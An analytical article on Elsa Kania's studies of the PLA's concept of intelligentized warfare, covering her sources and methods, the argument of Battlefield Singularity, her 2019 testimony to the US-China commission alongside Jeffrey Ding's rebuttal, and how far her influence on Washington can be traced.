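# Elsa Kania's analyses of Chinese intelligentized warfare

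## The Chinese idea of intelligentized warfare and how Kania studies it

Elsa B. Kania is an American political scientist who studies China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Much of her work concerns intelligentized warfare (智能化), the PLA's name for an expected form of war in which artificial intelligence matters as much as information technology does now. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) gave English-language readers an early detailed account of how Chinese officers had been discussing the idea in their own newspapers and journals, and argued that China could equal or overtake the United States in military AI.

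Kania studied information warfare before she turned to AI. Her undergraduate thesis at Harvard College traced the PLA's strategic thinking on the subject. She studied in Beijing on a Boren scholarship, a US government award for language study. She also had short posts at the Department of Defense and the cybersecurity company FireEye, and worked as an analyst at the Long Term Strategy Group, a consultancy. By late 2017 she was an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Elsa B. Kania* now lists her as an adjunct senior fellow with a Harvard doctorate in political science and a 2026 research fellowship at the Modern War Institute at West Point.

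In 2020, The Wire China called Kania one of the most prominent voices on US-China relations, especially on Chinese military strategy, in *Elsa Kania on How the US Can Mitigate Risk Responsibly*. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute posted the summary of *Battlefield Singularity* on its website. Many people who rely on her work cannot read the Chinese originals, so what they believe about the PLA depends partly on which texts she uses, how she translates them and how far she trusts them.

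She has published so much that the naval scholar Andrew Erickson, in *The Elsa Kania Bookshelf* (2021), summarized only a selection. The main works on intelligentized warfare are these:

- February 2017: *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an advisory body that Congress created
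- November 2017: *Battlefield Singularity*, the CNAS report
- June 2019: further testimony to the USCC
- April 2020: *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank
- May 2021: *Artificial Intelligence in China's Revolution in Military Affairs*, an article in the Journal of Strategic Studies
- 2025: *China's Command Revolution*, her Harvard dissertation

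### From mechanized to intelligentized war

PLA theorists classify modern war by the technology that most affects its outcome. Mechanized war depends on engine-powered machines such as tanks, warships and aircraft. Informatized war (信息化) depends on networks, sensors and precision weapons, so that a ship can fire at a target that a distant aircraft has found. In intelligentized war, software would take over some of the work of interpreting sensor data and deciding how to respond.

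According to Kania, the third form grew out of a problem in the second. As the PLA put information technology into its weapons and began to link its command systems, commanders got more data than their staffs could process. AI offered a way to handle that data at machine speed. In 2015, Major General Wang Kebin, who had directed the informatization department of the PLA's former General Staff, described the whole process as one information revolution in three steps: digitalization, networkization and intelligentization. Kania used his three terms, in Chinese, as the title of a June 2017 article for The Strategy Bridge, *数字化 – 网络化 – 智能化*.

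According to Wang, intelligentization completes informatization. Kania also describes it as a stage beyond informatization that will require deeper changes in the force, and Chinese writing supports both descriptions. The stages overlap. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), quotes the five-year plan for 2021–25, in which Chinese planners told the military to develop mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. Kania (2025), in a paper on PLA command, likewise treats AI as continuing a revolution in military affairs that has driven Chinese reforms since the 1990s, so "revolution" here can mean thirty years of procurement and reorganization.

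Chinese authors use terms borrowed from American debates to discuss how much the software would decide. The "loop" is the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A person *in* the loop approves each action. For example, a drone proposes a target and holds fire until the operator agrees. A person *on* the loop supervises a system that acts by itself, and can stop it. A person *out of* the loop takes no part once the system is running. The middle category is broad, since it includes both a supervisor who has ten minutes to object and one who has half a second.

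Kania chose the awkward English word "intelligentized", though she notes that "smart" was possible. She preferred "intelligentization" because an article in *China Military Science*, the journal of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had used that translation, and because it keeps the parallel with "informatization", whose Chinese original ends in the same suffix (化, roughly "-ization"). "Smart warfare" would have suggested better equipment, whereas the Chinese term in its broader sense means remaking a whole force.

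Writers also use the Chinese term, 智能化, in a narrower sense, to describe a single drone or device with some AI in it, so the word appears both in a general's forecast about the future of war and in a manufacturer's product description. Kania's Brookings paper adds that Chinese strategists speak of "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" more often than "autonomous weapons". An American reader who takes "intelligentized" to mean that a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human operator may therefore infer more than the author meant. CSET found no official guidance on the PLA's concepts for intelligentized warfare, and thinks the definitions are deliberately vague.

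### How the idea rose

The idea of intelligentized warfare predates the events that made it popular. Pang Hongliang, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University, published a book on it in the early 2000s, and engineers at the state missile maker CASIC took up "missile intelligentization" at about the same time. Senior leaders became interested later, and Kania links their interest first to the United States.

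In the mid-2010s the US Department of Defense announced a Third Offset Strategy, a programme to regain a military lead through technology. It followed two earlier offset efforts, the first built on nuclear weapons and the second on precision strike, stealth and battle networks. According to the Hoover Institution, the new programme centred on learning systems, human-machine teams and networked autonomous weapons. PLA researchers watched it closely. Their military had fallen behind in the previous wave of information technology, and they feared a second "generational gap". In January 2016 Pang returned to his theme in the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, with an article announcing the dawn of an intelligentized military revolution.

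Kania concludes that careful study of American plans influenced the PLA's first thinking about AI in war. Both sides' lists of uses included unmanned weapons, help for commanders, and machines that extend human stamina and skill, which supports her conclusion. But Pang's early book shows that the idea already had advocates in China, so the American plans gave them an argument for urgency rather than the idea itself.

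In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, defeated the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. Chinese strategists have long treated Go as a way to learn strategy, and the PLA responded to the match with high-level seminars. In early April *China Military Science* published a summary of one seminar, which covered the match and the intelligentization of military command. Participants came from the National Defense University, the National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Military Science, which advises the high command directly. In August the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party body that commands the PLA, cited AlphaGo's victory as proof of AI's "tremendous potential" in operational command, planning and decision support.

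Kania remarks that the PLA, which usually learns from other countries' wars, was here learning from a game. She takes the fascination as an early sign that the PLA might want to use AI in the commander's own work. The seminars are strong evidence of interest, because senior institutions took part and published the results within weeks. The analogy between Go and war is less convincing. Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao, writing in the *PLA Daily* in June 2017, likened the board to the battlefield and the player to the commander, but a Go player, unlike a commander, sees every stone on the board and knows that the rules will hold. Li Renbo and Huang Jin were more cautious in the Chinese military press that September. Kania cites their piece of "cool thinking" on the AI craze for the view that AI is not all-powerful and that real military needs should set the priorities.

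In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Most of the plan is economic. It aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion. It also listed military uses, among them command decision-making, defence equipment and "military deduction", which Kania reads as planning, war-gaming and simulation. Offices of the CMC were made jointly responsible for carrying out the plan.

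The plan relied on military-civil fusion (军民融合), China's national policy of sharing technology, people and resources among the armed forces, the defence industry, private companies and universities. Xi Jinping headed the Party commission set up in early 2017 to direct the policy. The speech-recognition company iFlytek, for example, obtained a licence to do business with the PLA in 2014 and, by Kania's account, was apparently working with it on voice recognition by 2017. The policy did not give the PLA free use of everything Chinese companies make. Kania noted in the same report that the PLA tended to buy from the traditional defence industry and that private firms might not always want to cooperate.

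Xi, who leads the Party and chairs the CMC, endorsed the idea in his October 2017 report to the 19th Party Congress, urging the armed forces to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". Kania reasonably treats these words as authoritative guidance, since a congress report sets the direction for the whole Party and state. A defence white paper of July 2019 also described intelligentized warfare as approaching. But Kania wrote that, as of April 2020, the CMC had not yet released a policy or official strategy setting out what military intelligentization required.

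### Reading the PLA from public sources

Kania works mainly from public Chinese-language material. In a one-paragraph note on method in *Battlefield Singularity*, she lists media reports, government plans, articles by civilian and military scholars, technical publications and other online sources, and describes her findings as a baseline for later research. She also drew on conversations with PLA academics. In *China's Command Revolution* she adds close reading of military textbooks and case studies from the PLA's history.

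Each type of source supports a different kind of conclusion. Official plans show what the state intends to organize and fund. In August 2017, for example, the science ministry and the CMC's Science and Technology Commission jointly issued a five-year plan for military-civil fusion in science and technology. Journals show what specialists are debating. In July 2016, Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya wrote in *China Military Science* about the problems that intelligentization would pose for command. Kania cites them when she suggests that the pace of combat could push officers to rely on AI. Textbooks and reference works show which terms have settled into official use. As early as 2011, the PLA's dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

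Kania also uses patents and company displays to study hardware. Niu Yifeng and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology hold a patent, dated September 2016, on a method for one operator to control several drones. Kania found that the patent includes the distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. The patent is good evidence that PLA engineers were working on the problem, but it does not show that any unit has the system.

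Displays call for even more caution. At the Zhuhai airshow in November 2016, the state electronics group CETC presented a swarm of 67 small drones, and in June 2017 it flew 119. Media reports on the demonstrations included a computer-animated sequence of a swarm hunting down and destroying a missile launcher. Kania warns that nobody can judge a machine's autonomy from its appearance, because a drone under remote control may look just like one that steers itself. She also warns that a display may be meant to mislead.

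A writer's rank matters as much as the type of document. In March 2016 Chen Hanghui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, published an essay on the military's news site predicting that combat might reach a "singularity", after which human thought could no longer keep up. Kania took her report's title from the phrase. Chen's post gave him no power to make anyone act on the forecast, and the essay is evidence only that an officer could publish such a thought. The Joint Staff Department's article of August 2016 has more authority, because the department is part of the staff of the body that commands the PLA. The article was presented as a study of Xi's remarks on a visit to the joint command centre, and it set out the kind of command system the force was to build. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi's prediction, in March 2017, that AI would bring a profound military revolution falls somewhere between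 the two. It was a forecast and not an order, but he directed the CMC's Science and Technology Commission at the time, so his opinion could influence research funding.

Kania does not set out a formal ranking of this kind, but she identifies many authors by their posts in her endnotes and attributes the idea of a singularity to "certain PLA thinkers". She cautions in footnotes that "the PLA" should not suggest a unified view, that technical and command officers probably differ, and that no agreed theory of AI in warfare yet existed. She is less careful in the main text, where she writes that "the PLA anticipates" a change in warfare and cites the summary of the AlphaGo workshop in an endnote. Readers who skip the notes will get a firmer impression of Chinese policy than the sources support. Even high-ranking sources have limits, since analysts at CSET regard high-level plans as poor indicators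 of AI development in practice.

Kania acknowledges that some of her evidence is thin. For example, she notes in a footnote that she had found only one public reference to a Central Military Commission expert group on unmanned systems.

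## The argument of "Battlefield Singularity"

Kania published *Battlefield Singularity* on 28 November 2017. Her argument begins with a military revolution that the PLA missed. While American forces were building networks, stealth aircraft and precision weapons, the PLA fell behind and struggled to mechanize and informatize to the level modern war required. From the 1990s it concentrated on what its officers call "trump card" weapons (杀手锏), which attack a stronger opponent's weak points. Jiang Zemin, then chairman of the CMC, wanted the weapons that "the enemy is most fearful of".

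The PLA's reliance on trump cards assumed that the United States had better technology. Kania argues that by 2017 the PLA no longer accepted this. In AI the United States had no decisive lead and might never gain one, so China could try to get ahead instead of looking for gaps in American defences. Liu Guozhi, the CMC's science and technology director, called this 弯道超车, or "overtaking on a bend", and added, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Kania had described the same change that September in The Strategy Bridge's *杀手锏 and 跨越发展*, which also discussed hypersonic weapons, directed energy and quantum technology. She did not expect the PLA to give up trump cards, such as a swarm of cheap drones sent to overwhelm an aircraft carrier's defences.

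She supports the argument with a precedent from the scholar Dima Adamsky. In the last military revolution the United States had the better technology, but Soviet theorists were the first to understand how it would change war. They described a "reconnaissance-strike complex", in which sensors pass targets directly to long-range weapons. In Kania's view, the PLA of 2017 had the technology it needed and was also working on the theory. The precedent is only partly encouraging for China, since the Soviet Union had the idea first but did not gain the lead from it. Kania accepts that much depends on whether a military can turn new technology into doctrine, training and working units.

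Kania is less consistent about how close China already was to the United States. In her summary, she writes that China still lags behind the United States in cutting-edge research. In her conclusion, she writes that China is "no longer in a position of technological inferiority" and has become "a true peer competitor". The two statements are consistent only if the second describes where China was heading.

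### Why China might succeed

Kania's first reason is state planning. Chinese leaders had included AI or robotics in several national plans since 2015, which made steady research funding likely. In March 2017, a national deep learning laboratory opened, led by the search company Baidu, with Tsinghua and Beihang universities among its partners.

China also had a great deal of data. Kania cites a projection that it would hold 20% of the world's data by 2020 and 30% by 2030. But she points out that the value of data depends on the task, and that the PLA might struggle to collect and share data on its own forces and its opponents'.

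China did not yet have an advantage in AI talent. In early 2017, LinkedIn counted about 850,000 filled AI positions in the United States and 50,000 in China, which ranked seventh in the world. Kania's case rests on China's capacity to catch up through new degree programmes and the recruitment of experts from abroad. She had better evidence for the quality of existing Chinese research. Chinese teams dominated ImageNet, a leading image-recognition contest, in 2016 and 2017, and researchers from China and the United States had about the same number of papers accepted at a major AI conference in 2017.

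Military-civil fusion matters most to the argument because private companies were doing much of the best work in AI, and the military that obtained it sooner would have an advantage. Kania gives the example of Li Deyi, who chaired the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, worked on self-driving cars and was also a major general in the PLA. The Ministry of State Security and the PLA's former Shenyang Military Region, on the North Korean border, both used a commercial translation system. A PLA department used cameras from the surveillance company Hikvision to record and analyse training exercises. The Pentagon, by contrast, faced companies that might refuse to work with it. The British laboratory DeepMind, for example, reportedly insisted on a ban on military use of its research when Google bought it.

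These examples show that civilian products were reaching Chinese security agencies, but translation software and cameras are easy to transfer, so the examples do not show that the PLA could get the most advanced research. Kania acknowledges that other algorithms would be harder to adapt and would need to be retrained on military data.

### The singularity and its source

The "singularity" in the report's title is the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to keep up. Suppose an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, and incoming missiles appear every two seconds. The officer can either fall behind or move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" by setting rules in advance and letting the system fire within them.

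Kania reports a forecast in which each side tries to use AI to decide faster than the other throughout a battle. Commanders keep the final authority but take no part in individual decisions. Machines do most of the fighting, while people plan, administer and command.

Kania attributes this forecast to "certain PLA thinkers". The endnotes supporting it, 16 in the summary and 91, 92 and 93 in the main text, all cite the same web article, published by Chen Hanghui in March 2016. Her June 2017 article for The Strategy Bridge also uses the plural "thinkers" and cites only Chen. Paul Scharre, who had written the preface to Kania's report, likewise attributes the idea to "some Chinese military scholars" in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, but quotes only Chen.

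In a footnote, Kania claims only that PLA thinkers openly discuss the possibility, and she doubts that they agree about it. One article cannot show how many officers shared Chen's view, or that anyone was planning for it. It also doesn't show a specifically Chinese way of thinking, since the retired American general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain published a similar forecast in July 2017, which they called "hyperwar".

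The argument about speed does not depend on Chen, since Kania notes that air defence and ship-borne missile defence were already highly automated. But shooting down missiles from a ship is a far more limited task than fighting an entire campaign at machine speed. Scharre thinks such a loss of control is unlikely in the near or medium term.

Kania also goes further than her own account of Chen's forecast, in which people end up on the loop, with authority over the machines. Elsewhere she writes of a recognition within the PLA that future war could require taking people *out of* the loop, and her only note to that sentence is the footnote in which she doubts there is a consensus. Scharre's translation of Chen allows either reading. It says the human brain "must give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines", and "most" could leave a commander with a veto or with very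 little.

Later research on the wider Chinese debate supports a milder reading. In *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida (2022) found an expectation that AI and human officers would normally make decisions together, each making up for the other's weaknesses.

### Five uses of AI

Most of Kania's evidence concerns what Chinese institutes were building. She divides it into five areas, ordered roughly by how close the PLA seemed to results, from closest to furthest.

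**Unmanned systems.** CETC demonstrated swarms of 67 and then 119 drones. Kania explains that swarms appeal to militaries because they spread their abilities over many cheap aircraft, so they can survive losses, and because defending against a swarm costs more than launching one. In August 2017 she saw a display at Beijing's Military Museum that showed swarms scouting, jamming and attacking an aircraft carrier. The rise from 67 to 119 shows that CETC could keep more drones in formation, but it is little evidence of how they would behave under fire or with their radio links jammed. The Jinghai, an unmanned boat from Shanghai University that reportedly steers itself around obstacles, had sailed in the South China Sea in 2013, and the PLA had since evaluated it.

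**Intelligence analysis.** Kania expected machine learning to help soon with the glut of sensor data, for example by searching satellite images. A laboratory at one of CETC's institutes was working on radar that adapts to its surroundings and on combining data from different sensors. She warns in a footnote that the PLA's services and departments kept their data in separate systems, a problem that algorithms alone can't fix.

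**Information warfare.** Researchers at a PLA university had developed ways to detect attacks that flood a network with traffic, and a CETC institute had a patent on using neural networks to spot intruders. Kania expected the PLA to use machine learning to find countermeasures to enemy radar and radio. She added that big data might let the PLA profile individuals and tailor psychological attacks to them.

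The PLA had little recent combat experience and relied heavily on simulation. Major General Hu Xiaofeng, of the National Defense University, was working on an artificial opponent for officers to fight in computer wargames. In September 2017 the university's joint operations college hosted a national final in which a program called CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat top human teams 7 to 1. In a later slide presentation, Kania (2019) listed thousands of rounds between people and machines or between machines, and suggested that such systems might help with planning and command. The score is good evidence that the program could play that wargame, but a real war lacks the fixed rules and clean records that a program can learn from in a game.

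Liu Zhong, of the National University of Defense Technology, had worked since 2006 on software to help commanders plan and decide faster. By December 2015 Liu's team had reportedly finished a new system, and some units had received it, at least for trials. Chinese media called it an "external brain" for commanders. Hu and other PLA researchers were also studying Deep Green, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It was meant to generate possible courses of action for a commander and predict the outcome of each. Kania thought the PLA could build something comparable in the foreseeable future.

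The evidence about Liu's system comes largely from admiring profiles in the state press. Kania found no detailed account of what the software did, yet she took the system as a sign that the PLA could be on track to improve its command of joint operations. She writes that without more technical detail it was "infeasible to evaluate the sophistication of reported advances", a general caveat that applies to this case and most of the others. Some of her claims are also hard to check. She writes that the PLA was funding AI to help fighter jets plan and decide in combat, but in the endnote she says only that the sources are available on request.

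The examples show that many Chinese institutions were working on military AI, and what they were working on. Kania saw much the same projects in the United States, though to her the PLA seemed more interested in wargames and command, while American work concentrated on immediate tactical uses. She also reports obstacles that Chinese authors had identified. Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao wrote in the *PLA Daily* that data on one's own forces is hard to assemble, that data on an enemy is even harder to assemble, and that the creative side of command could not yet be automated.

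### Distrust of people and of machines

Kania gives two answers on whether the PLA would let such systems act without people. In the summary, she writes that the PLA could prove less averse than the US military to taking humans out of the loop. In the body of the report, she thinks it unlikely to move soon to "full" autonomy. Both answers stem from senior PLA officers' distrust of their subordinates.

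PLA commanders tend to keep decisions at high levels. Better communications made this habit worse by letting a general bypass several layers of officers and direct a single unit or weapon, a practice the PLA calls "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥). AI appeals to such commanders because it offers a way around subordinates whose skill or loyalty they doubt, and because it suits a military tradition that treats command as a science. Lieutenant General Li Qiaoming, for example, had argued that big data would make command decisions more scientific.

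But commanders who are reluctant to delegate to junior officers may also be reluctant to delegate to AI. Kania points to the CMC's direct control of the PLA's missile, space and cyber forces. She also suggests that the PLA, as the Party's army, might resist any system that seemed to threaten the Party's authority. There are several signs that software can cause political embarrassment. In 2017, for example, the internet company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they criticized the Communist Party. Automated systems also often need more skilled operators, even though AI was supposed to solve the PLA's shortage of skilled people.

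In her June article, Kania described only the attraction, arguing that the PLA's habits could make it more inclined to exploit AI without worrying about humans in the loop. The November report adds the reluctance to delegate to machines, which makes the argument better, though harder to summarize.

The two effects are easier to reconcile if planning software is distinguished from autonomous weapons. A program that sorts reports and drafts plans gives a general more control, while a drone that picks its own targets takes some away. A commander who distrusts junior officers therefore has reason to want the planning software and to fear the drone. Kania does not draw the distinction this sharply, but it fits her finding that the PLA was especially interested in command support. The distinction does not solve the problem of speed. If every decision has to travel up to headquarters, a centralized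 force will fall behind sooner than one that lets junior officers decide, and it will face more pressure to automate.

Kania's comparison with the United States is weaker. For the American position, she cites a 2012 Pentagon directive requiring human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons and former defense secretary Ashton Carter's statement that the US military would "never" pursue "true autonomy". She found little discussion of law or ethics in PLA writing, and notes that the PLA often treats international law less as a limit on itself than as a weapon, a practice it calls "legal warfare" (法律战). She also quotes former deputy defense secretary Robert Work's prediction that authoritarian regimes would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions".

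This compares official American policy with essays by individual Chinese officers. The official positions differ less, since in December 2016 Chinese diplomats submitted a paper at the United Nations calling for international law to regulate fully autonomous weapons. Kania mentions the paper and doubts that it would bind the PLA. Her doubt is reasonable, but a lack of published debate does not show that officers had no scruples or rules. She also questions how long American restraint would last if rivals gained an advantage from autonomy, and how much that restraint meant in practice. She asks whether an officer who approves a target that machine learning has picked out of surveillance data is really in the loop.

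### What Kania recommended

Kania calls her analysis "necessarily somewhat speculative" because the available information is limited. She is bolder in her summary, where she writes that since China "may possess the potential" to equal or surpass the United States in AI, the US military "must recognize" the PLA as a true peer competitor. Many of her recommendations would make sense even if China's progress were slower than she feared.

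The first group of recommendations is about understanding the PLA. Kania wanted the Department of Defense to support research on China's defence laboratories and their private partners, and to run wargames in which the two sides had different command cultures as well as different equipment.

The second and longest group concerns American competitiveness. Kania supported tighter review of Chinese investment in sensitive technology and targeted limits on exports such as specialized AI chips. But she thought it difficult, if not infeasible, to stop knowledge and people crossing borders, and warned that clumsy controls could damage American innovation. Even perfect controls would not stop China's own research. She therefore gave as much weight to domestic policy. The Trump administration had proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget for intelligent systems by 10%, to $175 million,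 but Kania wanted research funding to grow. She also asked for scholarships, efforts to attract foreign talent, and short government posts for AI specialists from industry.

The last group deals with accidents and escalation. Kania proposed a working group of military and technical experts, thorough testing before deployment, and "circuit breakers" that could stop a system that went wrong. She thought a ban on autonomous weapons infeasible, because great powers would not give up capabilities they considered essential. She suggested talks with China instead, either among private experts or with officials attending informally. Two militaries might train their systems on different data, and in a crisis those systems could react to each other in ways neither side had foreseen. Kania thought Washington and Beijing both had reason to fear this and should discuss it while their programmes were still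 at an early stage.

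## The 2019 testimony and the influence of her work in Washington

On 7 June 2019, in a Senate office building, Kania testified for the second time to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The commission isn't a committee of Congress and can't write laws. It holds hearings to gather material for its annual report to Congress. *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), published by the commission, contains the transcript and the written statements.

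Kania testified on the AI panel with Jeffrey Ding and Helen Toner. Ding, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, published a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. Toner was director of strategy at CSET, where Kania had become a research fellow. Each witness had seven minutes to speak. Kania's written statement had about 300 notes.

### What had changed since 2017

By 2019, Kania could show that the idea of intelligentized warfare had moved from officers' essays into official guidance and teaching. She argued that Xi's 2017 endorsement had made it a guiding principle for the PLA's modernization. She cited his May 2018 visit to the Academy of Military Science, where he told researchers to concentrate on "strategic, frontier, and disruptive technologies".

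Her best new evidence was the 2017 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook that the PLA's National Defense University published outside the book's usual schedule. The edition's editor, Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, was the university's vice commandant. *Science of Military Strategy* now had a section on military competition in AI, which predicts that intelligent systems will dominate future battlefields and describes the change as a rare chance for "latecomer militaries" to overtake the leaders.

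The textbook first calls for a roadmap, drawn up at the top, that covers intelligent systems for every domain of war, new theories of how to fight with them, and matching changes in military organization. It then calls for the PLA to work on core technologies to take the initiative.

Kania noted that the PLA had not yet finalized its doctrine for intelligentized operations, so she still had to rely on the work of individual writers. Major General Li Bingyan, for example, proposed "light warfare" (光战争), which would combine autonomous systems with lasers and other directed-energy weapons in near-instant attacks. He developed the idea by studying the American Third Offset Strategy.

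Kania had firmer evidence about organizations. The Academy of Military Science had set up an institute for defence innovation with centres for AI and unmanned systems, and had already brought in several hundred researchers. The Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission was running new funds and contests. The army was concentrating on ground robots, the navy on undersea drones and autonomous submarines, and the air force on swarms. The Beijing Institute of Technology had started a class in developing autonomous weapons.

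She called these efforts "nascent" and told the commissioners that she could mostly describe activity and momentum, because results were still hard to evaluate. Even so, she said the PLA might surpass the US military in "the years, perhaps decades, to come". Her forecast covers such a long period that little evidence from the next few years could count against it.

Kania said the PLA was held back by a shortage of talent, weak training, slow revision of its doctrine, and trouble managing data and adapting as an organization. China also still depended on foreign suppliers for some core technologies. But she thought that starting from behind might help the PLA bring new weapons into service faster than the United States could, because it had fewer old ones to maintain.

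Her recommendations on research, education and foreign talent largely followed those of 2017. She also asked for full funding for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's office for bringing AI into military use. She thought the defence budget favoured maintaining old equipment over developing new capabilities. She again wanted narrow measures against technology theft, and in her notes she cited a 2015 case in which US prosecutors dropped charges against a professor they had accused of sharing technology with China.

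### Evidence that China means to surpass the United States

Kania opened by saying that the PLA aspired to equal and eventually surpass the US military. Commissioner Michael McDevitt asked whether this was her own opinion or came from an authoritative Chinese source. He had been looking for such a statement "from the lips or pen of Xi Jinping". Another commissioner, Kenneth Lewis, later asked her to send her sources to the staff in writing.

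Kania named Xi, Liu Guozhi and *Science of Military Strategy*. In her written statement, she quotes Xi telling the Politburo in August 2014 to "narrow the gap" and leapfrog ahead as fast as possible. In another passage, Xi urges latecomers to try to surpass their predecessor. Xi doesn't name the United States in either passage. Kania adds the name herself, and she told McDevitt that the textbook meant the United States "implicitly".

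Her inference is reasonable, since the PLA studies the US military as its "powerful adversary" and no other force was so far ahead of it. The quotations are good evidence of an ambition, but much weaker evidence of how or when China would achieve it.

Commissioner Roy Kamphausen said it was "logical and normal" for China, which had the world's second-largest economy, to want a military on a par with America's. He asked Kania why this ambition mattered and what worried her about AI in particular. He also asked whether it was a "fool's errand" to use technology to make up for a lack of combat experience.

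Kania had a minute to reply. She listed data fusion, electronic warfare, swarms, and undersea robots that could help hunt submarines. She agreed that there were reasons to doubt the PLA would succeed and that nobody should overestimate its achievements. But she didn't say whether software can replace experience, although much of the PLA's interest in wargames and command support depends on the answer.

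### Jeffrey Ding's case against the hype

Ding told the same panel that China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI. He blamed the contrary belief partly on what he called the "AI abstraction problem". People use "AI" for everything from fuzzy mathematics to drone swarms, and then try to say which country is ahead in it. Ding compared the two countries on narrower measures:

| Measure | China | United States |
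|---|---|---|
| Patent applications first filed at home that applicants then filed abroad | 4% | 32% |
| Citations of AI papers in 2016, compared with the world average | 15% fewer | 83% more |
| Share of the world's AI experts, by one narrow count | 2% | 41% |
| Share of open-source AI software mainly developed in the country | 13% | 66% |
| Military patents with "autonomous" or "unmanned" in the abstract, 2003–2015 | under 100 | over 700 |

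China did better on some other measures. It published 900 patents on facial recognition in 2017, against fewer than 150 in the United States, and its start-ups received 48% of the world's funding for new AI companies that year.

Estimates of the gap in AI talent between China and the United States vary widely by source. The Tencent Research Institute, using a broad definition of AI talent, counted half as many people in China as in the United States. In the LinkedIn figures that Kania used in 2017, the American total was seventeen times China's.

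The table row on military patents is the most relevant to Kania's subject. Ding took the figures from an unpublished dissertation by Jon Schmid and relied on them when he wrote that American military AI "laps the rest of the world". He admitted that patents are an imperfect measure, because militaries keep their most important systems secret. Schmid answered that producers often patent those systems' components.

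A bigger problem is that the count stops in 2015, before the AlphaGo match and most of the projects Kania described. It shows that the United States started well ahead, which Kania didn't deny, but it can't show whether China was catching up.

Ding also argued that the US military had learned from using drones in the field. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), AI was already part of military operations in Iraq and Syria. The PLA had no comparable experience.

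Commissioner James Talent asked Kania and Ding whether they disagreed, and both said not necessarily. Kania accepted that China was weak in core technologies in the near term, and Ding deferred to her on the Chinese military. Toner explained that Ding studied what China could do now, while Kania studied what it intended and hoped to do.

Toner then added that, by all the available indicators, China had "not yet had significant success". Kania objected that there was fairly robust evidence of real results, citing hypersonic weapons and the use of machine learning on satellite images. The satellite example supports her point, but hypersonic weapons are weaker evidence because a country can build them without being good at AI.

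Kania and Ding differed most over how quickly Washington should act. Ding thought the American lead gave Washington time to act carefully, and warned that industrial policy for technology often backfires. He preferred building up American research to blocking Chinese investment. Kania wanted to "surge" support for science and also to act against technology transfer. Their positions are compatible if Ding is right about conditions in 2019 and Kania is right about the trend, but a legislator would still have to choose how quickly to act.

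### How far her influence can be traced

Many people in Washington knew Kania's work. In July 2018 she had testified to the House Intelligence Committee about Chinese threats to American research. Kamphausen called her research "exhaustive" and referred to her earlier writing on combat experience. Robin Cleveland, the commission's vice chairman, introduced her as an official "Mad Scientist" of the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, which uses the title in a programme on the future of war. The title shows that the Army valued her ideas, but not that it changed its training or doctrine because of them.

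Other analysts used her work too. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, Allen (2019) thanked Kania for commenting on his draft and translating Chinese documents. He also thanked Ding and several others for translations.

Kania's vocabulary is harder to trace. No commissioner used the word "intelligentized" when questioning the panel. They mentioned "leapfrogging" and military-civil fusion, but both terms come from Chinese policy and many other analysts used them.

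Even people who had her testimony sometimes missed her caveats. Cleveland warned in her opening statement that China's military could make civilian research "freely deployable". Commissioner Andreas Borgeas later referred to the "seamless synergy" between China's commercial, military and civic sectors. Kania replied that the system was "not seamless yet". She said there must have been inertia to overcome if Xi had to head the commission on military-civil fusion himself.

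The USCC published its annual report that November. According to TechNode's (2019) summary, the report said that Chinese strategists saw AI as a "breakout technology" that could help them exploit American weaknesses, and that military-civil fusion was worrying because it was so broad and opaque. Kania had made similar points in June. The statement about strategists also reflects a distinction she drew, because it describes what they believe without claiming that the PLA can already use AI this way.

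But the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The two commissioners who chaired the hearing described China's technology drive and military-civil fusion as threats before any witness spoke. However, Cleveland said the commissioners had already read the written testimony, so Kania's could still have influenced their views.

Washington also had other sources that gave the same account. Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met foreign ministry officials, leaders of military AI research organizations and company executives. These conversations are a separate source from the documents Kania read, but his work is not fully independent of hers, since he used her translations and comments. Ding in turn cited Allen in his own testimony. Agreement within such a small group of specialists is weaker evidence than agreement among people who worked separately.

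Members of Congress had also warned about Chinese AI, with much weaker evidence than Kania's. In 2018, Representatives Will Hurd and Robin Kelly wrote in a House subcommittee paper that China's growing investment in AI put American leadership at risk. Ding found that the only evidence they cited for this was China's research spending across all fields.

An effect on policy is even harder to show. Other experts also favored Kania's main proposals. Toner, for example, asked for more basic research and easier immigration, and Ding wanted public-private partnerships and more work on preventing accidents. If Congress had done any of these things, the hearing would not show whose advice it had taken. The record shows that Kania had access to policymakers and that they took her seriously enough to question her sources, but not that she changed a budget or a law.

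### Her words in the press

Journalists also reported her analysis, with small but significant changes. Air Force Times' *Will China leapfrog the US in AI* (2019) quoted both Kania and Ding, and included Ding's warning that patents are an imperfect measure. It quoted Kania as saying that the PLA is drawn to AI "in part because it has fewer legacy systems".

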